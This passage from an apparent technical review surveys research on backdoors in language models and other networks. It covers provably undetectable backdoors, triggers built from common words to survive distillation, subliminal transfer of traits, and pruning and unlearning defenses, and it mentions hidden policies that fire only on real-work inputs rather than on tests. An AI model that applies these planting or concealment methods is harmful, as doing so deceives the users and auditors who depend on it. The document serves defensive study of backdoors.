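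Latent conditional policies fit the game less well than planted backdoors. No attacker inserts them at random points, and ARC warns that training a student from scratch could produce the same policy again. ARC does argue that $\varepsilon$ should be small enough in this case. If the hidden policy acted differently on a share of training inputs much larger than the reciprocal of the VC dimension, ordinary training would probably have removed it. This argument assumes the amount of training data grows in proportion to the number of weights.

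Christiano and colleagues also describe a defense that does not train students. It picks another function from the class at random, strongly favoring those that behave almost like the suspect model, and flags the input if the two disagree on it. With suitable starting probabilities, its guarantee is only a logarithmic factor weaker than that of voting. They hope a practical version could also detect unusual behavior in the original function.

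### Short rules that are hard to learn

The prediction method in the theorem takes exponential time, so nobody could use it on a large model. But Christiano and colleagues prove that every efficiently learnable class can be defended efficiently. A class is efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can find a good approximation to any function in it from random examples.

A short description does not make a function efficiently learnable. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) tested this with four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights. The models received lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023 and had to give a fixed response when a list met a secret condition.

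In the easy version, the condition was that the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, the model had to multiply each of the 16 numbers by its own secret multiplier, add the results, divide by 1,024, and check whether the remainder was at least 512. The secret takes 4 bits to specify in the easy version and 160 bits in the hard one.

After training with 10,000 triggered lists, the models reached 86 to 94 percent accuracy on new lists in the easy version. In the hard version they stayed at 50 or 51 percent, no better than chance, although they had memorized most of their training examples. Kaneko trained separate models to recognize triggers, as a defender might, using the same number of labeled examples. These reached 85 to 93 percent in the easy version and stayed at chance in the hard one.

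The failure comes from the difficulty of finding the multipliers, not from a lack of data. By the Occam bound, with 99 percent confidence, any set of multipliers that fits 10,000 random examples will be wrong on at most about 1.2 percent of new ones. But ordinary network training fails even with 16 numbers, and cryptographers assume that no efficient algorithm can solve much larger versions of the problem.

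Kaneko's main theorem shows that this difficulty also limits the attacker. If an attacker plants a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned training examples, and the backdoor works on new triggers, then the training process has learned the rule that identifies those triggers. A defender with as many labeled examples can run the same process to learn the rule. An attacker therefore cannot plant a backdoor this way if no efficient algorithm can learn its trigger rule.

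The defender still has to obtain triggered examples. In another experiment, the backdoor activated only when several secret strings appeared together. Kaneko used an existing search method to propose likely triggers and ran the backdoored model to label them. The resulting data were good enough for conditions with up to eight strings, though the defender usually needed about three times as many examples as with correct labels. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

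### Reading the mechanism instead of learning it

Some classes, including decision trees, have defenses that are faster than any learning algorithm. A decision tree checks single input bits until it reaches an answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a path that checks $k$ different bits applies to a fraction $2^{-k}$ of them. An exception for a very small fraction of inputs therefore requires a long path through the tree.

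Christiano and colleagues turn this into a defense that runs the tree only once. The defender counts the questions on the path and raises an alarm if there are too many. For trees with up to 1,000 possible endpoints, raising the alarm at 17 questions gives 99 percent confidence, provided the original and backdoored trees differ on fewer than one in 10 billion inputs. This works because picking out a rarer input requires more information, just as a longer trigger phrase takes more bits to describe.

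The same idea is harder to apply to formulas that combine bits with "and" and "or". Thomas Read found a formula that differs from a simple one on a single input but has no step that looks unusual. On random inputs, every "and" and "or" in it receives each possible combination of values at least one-eighth of the time. A shorter equivalent formula reveals the rare condition. With 20 input bits, it mentions variables 21 times, compared with 55 in the longer one. In this case, lossless compression would help a defender find the trigger.

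### When obfuscation defeats the defender

Obfuscation can make the shorter version practically impossible to find. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a program without changing its behavior. If two programs have the same length and behavior, no efficient algorithm can tell from the rewritten version which one was obfuscated. Computer scientists have constructed such obfuscators under well-studied assumptions about which problems are hard.

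Christiano and colleagues prove that small circuits cannot be defended efficiently if such obfuscators exist and if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A circuit is "small" if its number of logic gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. The original and backdoored circuits in the proof give different outputs only on the trigger. An efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing, even when given the whole circuit and the trigger.

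Small circuits have a fairly low VC dimension, and a single input is an exponentially small share of all inputs, so the voting defense would almost always succeed with unlimited time. A limit on description length is therefore not enough for a practical defense, which has limited time. Obfuscation is also one obstacle to proving Christiano's intuition about minimal circuits.

The theorem does not give the number of bits a particular obfuscated model needs. Current obfuscation methods are too inefficient for practical use, so a model with a working code of $10^8$ bits probably does not contain a backdoor made this way, though a more compact method would weaken that conclusion. It is also unknown whether an efficient defense exists for circuits of small depth, in which every signal passes through only a few gates.

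ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a precise construction, but that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers already struggle to understand how networks work. Information about the training process might help a defender detect a backdoor. In the proof, a defender who had the secret key used to build the original circuit could detect the backdoor easily.

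*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result under the same assumptions. A supplier who trains a network by any method and then obfuscates it, perhaps to protect trade secrets, can add a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with access to all the weights. Seeing examples of triggered inputs does not help anyone else create new ones. The extension to language models also requires a method for hiding messages in ordinary text.

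In their theorem, the clean model is obfuscated as well as the backdoored one, so the theorem doesn't cover a customer who insists on an unobfuscated model. A program short enough for a person to read and understand would satisfy that customer, but a low bit count alone would not, because a short program can still be unreadable.

### Backdoors in random weights

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) had already proved two results that do not require obfuscation. The first applies to any classifier and uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can create. The backdoored model behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ.

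This backdoor is hidden from people who can only run the model. However, the signature check adds to the model's description, and someone who reads a short lossless program for the model might notice it. That reader still could not find a trigger, because the program contains only a test that the trigger must pass, unlike the toy classifier's program, which contains the exceptional string itself.

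The second result covers backdoors that remain hidden even from someone who has all the weights and training data. It applies to two types of network with a single hidden layer and randomly generated weights. The attacker changes only how those weights are generated and then trains the network normally. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored network from a clean one, assuming that certain problems are hard. For one network type these problems involve lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and for the other they involve hidden patterns in random data.

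This theorem also applies to measurements of code length, because a practical compression program is an efficient algorithm that takes the weights as input. If backdoored networks consistently compressed to a different length than clean ones, the program could be used to tell them apart, which would contradict the theorem. For these networks, a measured length therefore provides no evidence about whether a supplier planted this backdoor.

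The theorem does not guarantee that only the attacker can manipulate the model. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that in the lattice-based version, someone without the secret can efficiently find stronger manipulations than the backdoor provides.

### A backdoor that adds no bits

Bogdanov and colleagues describe a backdoor hidden even from tests with unlimited computing time. Their networks can have many layers but must meet three conditions. The first layer must have fixed random weights and map $n$ input numbers to $m$ numbers, where $m$ is much smaller than $n$. The remaining layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range.

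The attacker knows how to change any input into a quite different one that gets almost the same output from the network. For example, a system that compares images could treat a picture and the attacker's altered copy as nearly identical. The attacker cannot choose the output, so the backdoor gives less control than the one in the street-sign classifier.

The proof shows that the weights of clean and backdoored networks have almost the same probability distribution, so no test of the weights can distinguish them with an advantage of more than about $\sqrt{m/n}$, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. For a first layer that reduces $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ numbers to $m = 100$, this is about 1 percent. The limit applies even to a test given each network's exact Kolmogorov complexity.

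The counting argument fails here because the backdoor does not add a rule to the model. Almost every clean network of this type also has pairs of different inputs with nearly identical outputs. The attacker has only arranged to know how to find them, and keeps that information outside the network. In the earlier notation, $h$ is practically zero, so even a model with no spare capacity can have this backdoor.

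Finding such pairs without the attacker's information would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. Bogdanov and colleagues also tried the backdoor on a network that compares small images of clothing. The theorem gives little assurance there, because the network's first layer reduces 784 pixels to 256 numbers, which makes $\sqrt{m/n}$ about 57 percent.

Most networks in use do not meet the conditions of these theorems, because training changes all of their weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the 2022 proof requires weights drawn from a known random distribution, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of trained weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the approach to modern networks. Defenses that examine the weights failed against its backdoor in experiments, but the paper does not prove that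 every efficient test would fail.

### Controlling the randomness or replacing the model

A customer can block the attacks on random weights by supplying the random numbers and requiring the supplier to prove that training used them correctly, as Goldwasser and colleagues suggest. Alternatively, several servers could generate the numbers together, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest. Proofs of correct training currently take much more work than the training itself, and they do not help a customer who also relies on the supplier to design the training method.

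Prequential coding offers a similar check if the receiver can repeat the training. If the receiver generates the starting weights independently, the supplier cannot tamper with them. This protection comes from controlling how the network was made, and it would work equally well if the code were long.

A customer can also make a backdoor harmless without finding it. One method from the 2022 paper is to run the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and average the answers. This works if the correct answer changes smoothly with the input and the attacker's changes to the input are small compared with the noise. An attacker who can make larger changes unnoticed can get around it.

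*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes build a clean model by querying the suspect one, without looking at its weights. The guarantees depend on the correct outputs having a suitable mathematical structure, such as being close to a linear function of the input. The defender uses this structure to correct the suspect model's outputs, so the suspect model does not have to be short or simple.

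## Experiments with distilled students

The voting defense described above trains students on a suspect model's outputs, and it works because the students' training examples almost never include the trigger. Ordinary distillation also trains on a model's outputs, but it usually produces a single student, which replaces the teacher. The theory suggests that this student should not inherit a backdoor with a rare trigger. Researchers test this by planting a known backdoor in a teacher, distilling the teacher into a student, and measuring the student's attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behavior appears.

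The result depends heavily on how much of the teacher's output the student trains on. In sequence distillation, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote. In logit distillation, it trains to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which are computed from raw scores called logits. Suppose a backdoor raises the probability that an answer begins with "Sorry" from 0.01 to 0.1 percent on some ordinary prompts. The teacher would still begin only about one in 1,000 answers to those prompts with "Sorry", so the change would be hard to detect from its text, but the tenfold increase would appear in its probabilities on every one of those prompts.

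### How closely students match their teachers

Even without a backdoor, a student may be a poor copy of its teacher. Stanton and colleagues first trained a student to imitate a small network that reads handwritten digits. The student had the same architecture, and after training on as many as 760,000 images, it agreed with the teacher on more than 99 percent of new digits. A larger network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes was much harder to copy. Extra training images raised the agreement only modestly, and it stayed far below 99 percent.

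In both cases a perfect copy was possible, because a student with the same architecture could have had the teacher's exact weights. Stanton and colleagues therefore ruled out a lack of capacity as the main cause. One problem was that training often failed to make the student match the teacher even on the images used for distillation. They also examined whether those images were enough to determine how the teacher behaves on other images.

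A recommended control for measuring fidelity is to distill a second student, in the same way, from an independently trained teacher. If the second student agrees with the original teacher as often as the first student does, the agreement reflects only that all the models are good at the task.

Good performance does not indicate fidelity in language models either. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between how often students agreed with their teachers and how well they performed on reasoning tasks.

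Hidden behaviors can be far rarer than these ordinary copying errors, so even the digit student could easily miss one.

### Backdoors with rare triggers

In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested six standard backdoors in Llama2, an open language model with 7 billion weights. Each backdoor made the model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. They used logit distillation on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions, to train a student that started as a clean copy of Llama2's chat version. They then sent each model 300 harmful requests, and a language model judged the answers. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

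| Trigger | Teacher, with trigger | Student, with trigger | Student, no trigger |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One rare token | 23.3 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| Any one of several tokens | 10.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Several tokens together | 36.7 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| The phrase "Current year: 2024" | 21.0 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| A topic chosen by the attacker | 19.3 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| "SUDO" at the end of the prompt | 93.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

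Most of these backdoors were weak even in the teacher, so there was little to pass on. But the "SUDO" backdoor, which worked 93 percent of the time in the teacher, also disappeared. De Muri and colleagues attribute the losses to the distillation data, because the trigger tokens appeared in at most about 1 percent of Alpaca's instructions.

The student was as large as the teacher, so limited capacity cannot explain the losses. The student also never contained the backdoor, and keeping a backdoor out during distillation is easier than removing one from a model that already has it.

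### Triggers made of common words

An attacker who expects distillation can choose a different trigger. De Muri and colleagues combined three tokens that are each common in the distillation data but rarely occur together. They finetuned the teacher without the clean examples whose instructions contained any of these tokens, so the tokens appeared mostly in poisoned examples. A single trigger token then shifts the teacher's probabilities slightly toward the planted behavior, usually without changing the text it writes. This shift is present in many ordinary examples, and the student learns from it to associate the tokens with the behavior.

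This attack often worked, succeeding on up to about 60 percent of triggered requests in the main experiments, which distilled an 8-billion-weight Llama model into one with 3 billion weights. The success rate varied widely with the data. It was 23.9 percent when the attacker chose triggers for Alpaca alone and the user distilled on Alpaca, and 59.9 percent when the attacker prepared for three datasets and the user distilled on ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations.

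Some students had become less safe in general, so their high rates of answering harmful requests with the trigger do not show that they inherited a backdoor. A Qwen student answered 63.3 percent of harmful requests with the trigger and 45.3 percent without it, and a Mistral student answered about 21 percent either way. A harmless backdoor that made the model answer in French gave clearer results. Students from three model families answered in French 50 to 69 percent of the time with the trigger and at most 3.3 percent of the time without it.

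De Muri and colleagues also removed all Alpaca instructions that contained a trigger token and then gradually put them back. The more of these instructions the distillation data contained, the better the backdoor transferred. Most of the effect came from instructions with exactly one of the three tokens.

This doesn't contradict the theorem about voting, which concerns only functions that output 0 or 1. A teacher with a trigger made of common words may produce the same text as a clean model on almost all inputs, but its probabilities differ on many ordinary inputs.

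### Sampled text and full probabilities

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared the two kinds of distillation directly. Their teachers were a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights and a Gemma model with 4 billion, both finetuned to refuse any request that contained a trigger. Each teacher had one student of its own size and one smaller student. The distillation data was either 3,000 number sequences or 3,000 questions from Dolly, a public collection of instructions. Neither dataset contained an example of the backdoor.

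The table gives the percentage of triggered requests that each student refused, for a trigger made of the common words "name", "difference" and "many". The teachers refused 99 and 100 percent.

| Student | Numbers, sequence | Numbers, logit | Dolly, sequence | Dolly, logit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen, 1.7 billion weights | 0.5 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen, 0.6 billion | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
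| Gemma, 4 billion | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 85.5 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 56.5 |

Sequence distillation transferred essentially none of the refusal behavior. Across the study's four triggers, its students refused an average of 1.7 percent of triggered requests, slightly fewer than the 2.2 percent they refused before distillation. Students trained by logit distillation refused an average of 20.5 percent.

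Rare triggers also transferred to some extent, which De Muri and colleagues had not found. After logit distillation on Dolly, the Gemma student with 4 billion weights refused 41.5 percent of requests containing the made-up word "BadMagic" and 46 percent of those containing the number 19152. This may be because these teachers responded to the trigger almost every time. Assistants also already refuse some requests, so the student may have needed to learn only when to refuse. Distillation therefore may not remove every backdoor with a rare trigger.

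The smaller students inherited less than the larger ones, but probably not for lack of room, since even the smallest has room for millions of times the 1,135 bits estimated earlier for a backdoor. Unlike the students of the teacher's own size, the smaller students did not share the teacher's base model, which may explain some of the difference. Some of it may also be chance, because Mansurov and colleagues ran most conditions only once.

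The students inherited their teachers' refusals, but none ever reproduced exactly the one fixed sentence the teachers had learned. Searching only for this sentence would have given every student a success rate of zero. Mansurov and colleagues instead used a language model to judge the answers, and it agreed with human labels on 49 of 50 sampled answers.

The results were different for knowledge of benchmark questions. Mansurov and colleagues finetuned other teachers on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, or on the training questions of ARC-Challenge, an easier science test. On average, students improved with both kinds of distillation and both kinds of data, although a few scores fell. Sequence distillation on Dolly raised the average GPQA score from 26.3 to 31.1 percent, and number sequences alone raised it to 29.4 percent.

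Part of this gain does not come from the teacher's benchmark training. The smallest Qwen student's GPQA score rose from 26.3 to 28.3 percent after training on number sequences from a teacher without benchmark training, and to 29.8 percent with sequences from a benchmark-trained teacher. The last two scores differ by only three of the test's 198 questions. The ARC result is more convincing, because the same student scored 47.4 percent with sequences from a teacher without benchmark training and 56.3 percent with sequences from the benchmark-trained one.

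Mansurov and colleagues explain the contrast by how often each property affects the teacher's outputs. Benchmark training changes the output probabilities in many places, whereas a backdoor changes them little when the trigger is absent. Description length cannot explain which backdoors survived, because each teacher's backdoor had the same description length in every column of the table. Whether the same student inherited the backdoor depended on what information about the teacher's outputs it was trained on.

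### Triggers that change during distillation

A student that inherits a backdoor may respond to different inputs than its teacher. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made teacher models refuse with a fixed sentence when the instruction contained the meaningless string "tq". For some teachers the string appeared at a random place in the instruction, and for others always at the end. They distilled each teacher into a smaller student on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger. The students learned from both the teacher's text and its probabilities.

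They then tested teachers and students on 120 new instructions, using "tq" and six other two-letter strings such as "zx" and "qv". A selective backdoor is triggered by "tq" but not by the other strings. The table gives the percentage of answers that began with the planted sentence, averaged over three teachers of each kind.

| Model and trigger position | Teacher, "tq" | Teacher, other strings | Student, "tq" | Student, other strings |
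|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen, random | 96 | 51 | 16 | 19 |
| Qwen, end | 100 | 99 | 95 | 44 |
| Llama, random | 100 | 38 | 47 | 28 |
| Llama, end | 100 | 71 | 97 | 6 |
| Gemma, random | 100 | 14 | 79 | 26 |
| Gemma, end | 100 | 13 | 97 | 17 |

The Llama teachers with the trigger at the end refused after most two-letter strings, but their students refused almost only after "tq", so the students' rule was narrower. The Gemma students with a randomly placed trigger refused after the wrong strings more often than their teachers did, so their rule was broader. The Qwen students with a randomly placed trigger hardly learned the backdoor.

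A longer trigger also became broader in the students. Sumit and colleagues trained Qwen teachers to refuse when an instruction ended with "Please keep in mind the current regulatory climate." The students still refused about 96 percent of the time after this sentence, but they refused 56 percent of the time after other polite closing sentences, compared with 45 percent for the teachers.

The trigger's position also affected how often the models refused. Gemma teachers that had learned the trigger only at the end still refused 44 to 89 percent of the time when it appeared inside the instruction. Their students refused only 10 to 14 percent of the time there, but 85 to 88 percent when it came at the end. An auditor who knew the string but tested it only inside instructions could wrongly conclude that distillation had removed most of the backdoor.

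Because of these changes, someone who found a student's complete trigger rule would still not know which other strings or positions activate the teacher's backdoor.

### Backdoors that students learn from the data

A backdoor in a student does not prove that its teacher had one. Sumit and colleagues trained more students on the same prompts without a teacher, using human-written answers for the clean prompts and the planted refusal for the 150 triggered ones. With the trigger at the end, the Llama and Gemma students trained this way learned the backdoor almost as well as the distilled students did, and refused 87 to 93 percent of triggered requests.

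The Qwen student, with 0.5 billion weights, refused only about 10 percent of requests ending in "tq" when trained without the teacher. The rate rose to 62 percent when the teacher's text replaced the human answers to the clean prompts, and to 95 percent when the teacher's probabilities were added. The 150 triggered examples had the same target in the first two cases, so the increase from 10 to 62 percent came from the other 2,850 answers.

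Sumit and colleagues suggest that the teacher's text is easier to imitate, which may leave the student more capacity for the poisoned examples. Even so, the small student had enough capacity to learn the backdoor, since a network of the same size learned it in the other runs. An evaluator who saw only the student trained on human answers might have concluded that half a billion weights were too few to learn it.

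None of the students learned the backdoor when the distillation data contained no triggered prompts. This may be less reassuring than it looks, because Sumit and colleagues counted only answers that began with the exact planted sentence. By a similarly strict measure, none of Mansurov's students had a backdoor either, but a judge found that one of them refused 85.5 percent of triggered requests.

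In a more extreme case, an image classifier used as a teacher helped to create a backdoor in its student that the teacher did not have. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, slightly altered pictures of deer so that a clean teacher mistook them for frogs, then added a small white square. The student learned from the teacher's wrong answers to associate the square with frogs, and then classified 99 percent of ordinary deer pictures with the square as frogs. The teacher did not respond to the square on ordinary pictures.

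This attack needs the altered pictures. It almost always fails if the attacker merely adds the square to ordinary deer pictures and labels them as frogs, because a student trained only to match the clean teacher's probabilities doesn't use the labels. With the altered pictures, the attack succeeded about 75 percent of the time even when they replaced only a tenth of the deer pictures, or 500 of the 50,000 training images.

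Ma and colleagues also shrank the student from 11.17 million to 3.01 million weights, and the attack success rate stayed between 99 and 100 percent. At 4 bits per weight, the smallest student would take 12 million bits, so a network far smaller than current language models has ample room for a simple backdoor.

In *BackWeak*, Wang and Zhao (2025) studied the opposite situation, in which the teacher was backdoored and the distillation data was clean. Their trigger was a faint pattern spread over the image. They finetuned the teacher very gently, so that the backdoor also slightly affected its outputs on ordinary images, and then distilled it into smaller networks with different architectures. The teacher and students were trained on separate sets of images. With standard distillation on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the attack succeeded in 93 to 99 percent of cases. On a set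 of larger photographs, it succeeded in 70 to 81 percent.

Such figures need to be compared with those from models that have no backdoor, because some patterns cause errors in almost any classifier. Wang and Zhao found that their pattern made clean student models predict the attacker's class less than 4 percent of the time on CIFAR-10, while the pattern from an earlier attack did so about 95 percent of the time. A high success rate for the earlier pattern would therefore be poor evidence that a student had inherited a backdoor.

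*Taught Well Learned Ill* describes teachers with backdoors that are inactive in the teacher but become active in a student distilled from it, even when the distillation data is clean. A teacher can therefore pass a test for backdoors and still produce a student that fails it. Wang and Zhao suspect that the trigger in this attack also confuses clean models, and that the teacher has only learned to ignore it. Whether or not they are right, a clean test result for the teacher does not show that the student will pass.

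### Subliminal learning

Students can also acquire traits from seemingly unrelated data, an effect known as subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher a preference for a particular animal and had it write number sequences. They removed any explicit mention of the animal, but a student trained on the numbers still acquired the preference.

Their explanation assumes that teacher and student start with the same weights. A small change to the teacher's weights then alters its outputs in a characteristic way, and training the student to reproduce those outputs tends to change its weights in a similar direction, even when the outputs are only numbers. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights, which suggested that a shared base model might be necessary.

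Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that it helps but is not necessary. They repeated the experiment using Pythia models with 160 million weights, varying whether teacher and student shared their starting weights and the order of their training data. They counted how many students preferred the animal more strongly than every comparison student trained on neutral numbers.

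When teacher and student shared the same base model, 97 percent of the students passed this test, and the probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points among them. When both the starting weights and the data order differed, 19 percent passed, with a typical rise of 0.8 points. A small experiment could easily miss a rise of this size. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required long training that made the student worse at predicting text.

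With logit distillation, however, sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs from different families.

Some of the information was in how often each number appeared. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random one, drawn according to how often the biased teacher began its answers with each number. This removed any pattern in the order of the numbers, but Pythia students still acquired 40 to 92 percent of the original preference. OLMo students acquired only 5 to 36 percent.

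A preference for an animal is much easier to pass on than a backdoor, because it can affect the teacher's outputs on any prompt. Mansurov's same-size students shared a base model with their teachers and also trained on numbers, yet sequence distillation passed on almost none of the backdoor. Whether a latent conditional policy transfers probably depends on whether its condition, or something related to it, affects the teacher's outputs during distillation. If a policy activates only when inputs look like real work, and all the distillation prompts look like exercises, the student's training data may contain little sign of it. But none of these experiments tested a policy that arose without anyone planting it.

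### Distillation after unlearning

A student's starting weights can matter even when its outputs match the teacher's almost perfectly. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) studied unlearning, which means training a model to lose an unwanted ability. Unlearned models often regain the ability after a few steps of finetuning, which suggests the weights still contain most of it.

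In one experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean text, and another of the same size on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model and a network with random starting weights to each match the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages. Both students learned to match the English-only model closely.

The formerly bilingual student nevertheless learned Korean quickly afterwards, while the student that started from random weights needed about as long as the English-only model. Training the formerly bilingual student to agree almost perfectly with a model that had never seen Korean did not remove its hidden ability.

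A description of how to use Korean could therefore be short given the formerly bilingual student's weights, which already contain most of what is needed, but would have to be much longer given the other student's. This is an interpretation of the result, since Lee and colleagues measured training steps, not bits. Their result does show that comparing outputs can miss a large difference in what two networks contain.

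The experiment also explains why distillation can help with real unlearning methods. Lee and colleagues used three such methods to suppress Korean in one set of models, and multiplication and division in another. They then distilled each unlearned model into a randomly initialized network of the same size. The students regained the lost abilities more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases about as slowly as models that had never seen the unwanted data. The benefit was smaller when unlearning had worked poorly. One arithmetic teacher scored only 62 percent on addition and subtraction, which it was supposed to retain, and still solved 6.8 percent of the multiplication and division problems.

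Training a network from random weights takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the teacher. They shrank its weights, mixed in random noise and then trained the copy to recover the teacher's outputs. More damage made the lost ability harder to regain but also required more training. At the strongest setting, the resulting model was as resistant to relearning the ability as one trained from scratch on filtered data, and it used 60 to 80 percent of the computation.

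An unlearned ability differs from a backdoor in that it returns after finetuning rather than in response to a trigger. Still, a student that starts from random weights has no leftover rules from its teacher, while one that starts from the teacher's weights may keep rules that never affect its outputs during distillation. Pruning and quantization may also preserve such rules, since they modify the teacher's own weights. A student that starts from another pretrained model avoids the teacher's leftover rules but may have others from its own pretraining.

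### What a student reveals about its teacher

If distillation usually removes backdoors, a clean student is weak evidence of a clean teacher. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a teacher has a backdoor. Suppose also that distillation removes 95 percent of backdoors, and that clean teachers always produce clean students. If the student turns out to be clean, the probability that the teacher has a backdoor falls only to

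$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.95}{0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90} \approx 9.5\%.$$

If distillation removed only 5 percent of backdoors, a clean student would lower the probability that the teacher has a backdoor to about 0.6 percent. A distillation method that preserves backdoors therefore gives better evidence about the teacher, but its students are more dangerous to deploy.

The calculation assumes that the evaluator can tell whether the student is clean. In these experiments, researchers could test for the backdoor because they had planted it. An evaluator who knew the trigger could simply try it on the teacher. An evaluator who doesn't know the trigger can rely only on general experience with the distillation method. That experience is a reason to prefer the student, but it doesn't test this particular teacher.

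For deployment, the evidence favors sequence distillation on prompts that an attacker could not influence, with a student whose starting weights come from a trusted source. This gives a backdoor few ways to reach the student. The student could still pick up broad traits from the teacher's text, or the planted behavior itself if the prompts happen to activate it.

The student may also lose abilities that its users need. In experiments by Sumit and colleagues, teachers scored 55 to 64 percent on a test of general knowledge, and their much smaller students scored 37 to 46 percent. Because a student is a lossy copy, it may also lose a rule for a rare emergency.

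A student's backdoor may come from the teacher, the distillation data or the student's starting weights. Sumit and colleagues recommend training another student on the same data without the teacher. If that student learns the same backdoor, the data alone is enough to explain it.

A backdoored student proves that a model of its size has the capacity for the backdoor. A student without the backdoor doesn't prove that the model is too small, because a student can have ample capacity and still not learn the rule. Finding the size at which a model becomes too small would require much smaller students, trained on data that clearly demonstrates the backdoor. Even the image classifier with 3 million weights was not small enough to reach that limit.

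## Experiments with pruning, quantization and low-rank approximation

Distillation trains a new network on the teacher's outputs, whereas pruning, quantization and low-rank approximation change the original weights directly, so the compressed network keeps whatever the original contained unless the changes happen to destroy it.

### Three ways to shrink the same weights

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, and the share of zeros is the network's sparsity. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights, usually the ones closest to zero. Structured pruning removes whole units, such as neurons, layers or attention heads (the parts of a transformer that carry information between tokens). A compromise called 2:4 pruning removes two of every four consecutive weights. *Silent Until Sparse* (Guo, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports that some graphics chips can run networks with this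 regular pattern up to twice as fast.

Quantization, which also provides a way to measure code length, keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits.

Low-rank approximation replaces a weight matrix with the product of two smaller matrices. For example, a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers. The product of a 4,096-by-256 matrix and a 256-by-4,096 matrix has the same shape, but the two factors contain only about 2.1 million numbers. The shared dimension, 256, is the rank of the approximation.

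Pruning, quantization and low-rank approximation don't make a network small enough to rule out a backdoor by counting bits. Pruning 90 percent of a billion 4-bit weights leaves 400 million bits of weights, plus about 470 million bits to record their positions if the positions follow no pattern. The total is about 765,000 times the 1,135 bits estimated earlier for a backdoor, so if pruning removes a backdoor from such a network, it isn't because the backdoor no longer fits.

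Researchers have tested whether backdoors occupy a small, separate part of the network that ordinary tasks hardly use. If they do, compressing the network could destroy a backdoor before doing much harm to anything else.

### Dormant neurons in small classifiers

Liu and colleagues tested this idea in 2018 on networks that recognize faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. The triggers were a pair of sunglasses, a noise pattern and a sticky note. The team ran clean inputs through each network and measured the average activity of every neuron in one late layer. They then removed neurons one by one, starting with the least active.

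A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell when the backdoor stops working, so Liu and colleagues used accuracy on clean inputs to decide when to stop pruning. By the time that accuracy had dropped by about 4 percent, the attack success rate had fallen from 99 to 0 percent for faces, from 77 to 13 percent for speech and from 98 to 35 percent for traffic signs. In each case the backdoor failed abruptly, after they had removed 68 to 82 percent of the layer's neurons.

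But a backdoor can share neurons with the normal task. Liu and colleagues also produced networks in which clean and triggered inputs activated the same neurons, and pruning these networks damaged the normal task first. Accuracy on clean faces had fallen below 23 percent by the time the backdoor weakened. In the traffic-sign network, about 3 percent of the layer's neurons were enough for both the normal task and the backdoor. Pruning nearly all of a network's unused neurons can therefore still leave room for a backdoor.

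The final method, fine-pruning, removes dormant neurons and then finetunes the network on clean data. It reduced the success rate of the ordinary backdoors to 0 percent for faces, 2 percent for speech and 29 percent for traffic signs. For the backdoors that shared neurons with the normal task, the rates were 0, 0 and 37 percent. The traffic-sign rates are higher partly because any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker.

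Finetuning without pruning left the ordinary traffic-sign backdoor with a 92 percent success rate. Clean inputs hardly activate the neurons behind such a backdoor, so training on clean inputs hardly changes them.

### Pruning backdoored language models

The results for language models are less clear. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They tried five kinds of pruning: removing attention heads, MLP layers (which process each token separately), the smallest weights in the whole network, the smallest weights in each layer, and random weights. They tested each at sparsities of 0, 10, 50 and 90 percent. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives about 25 percent.

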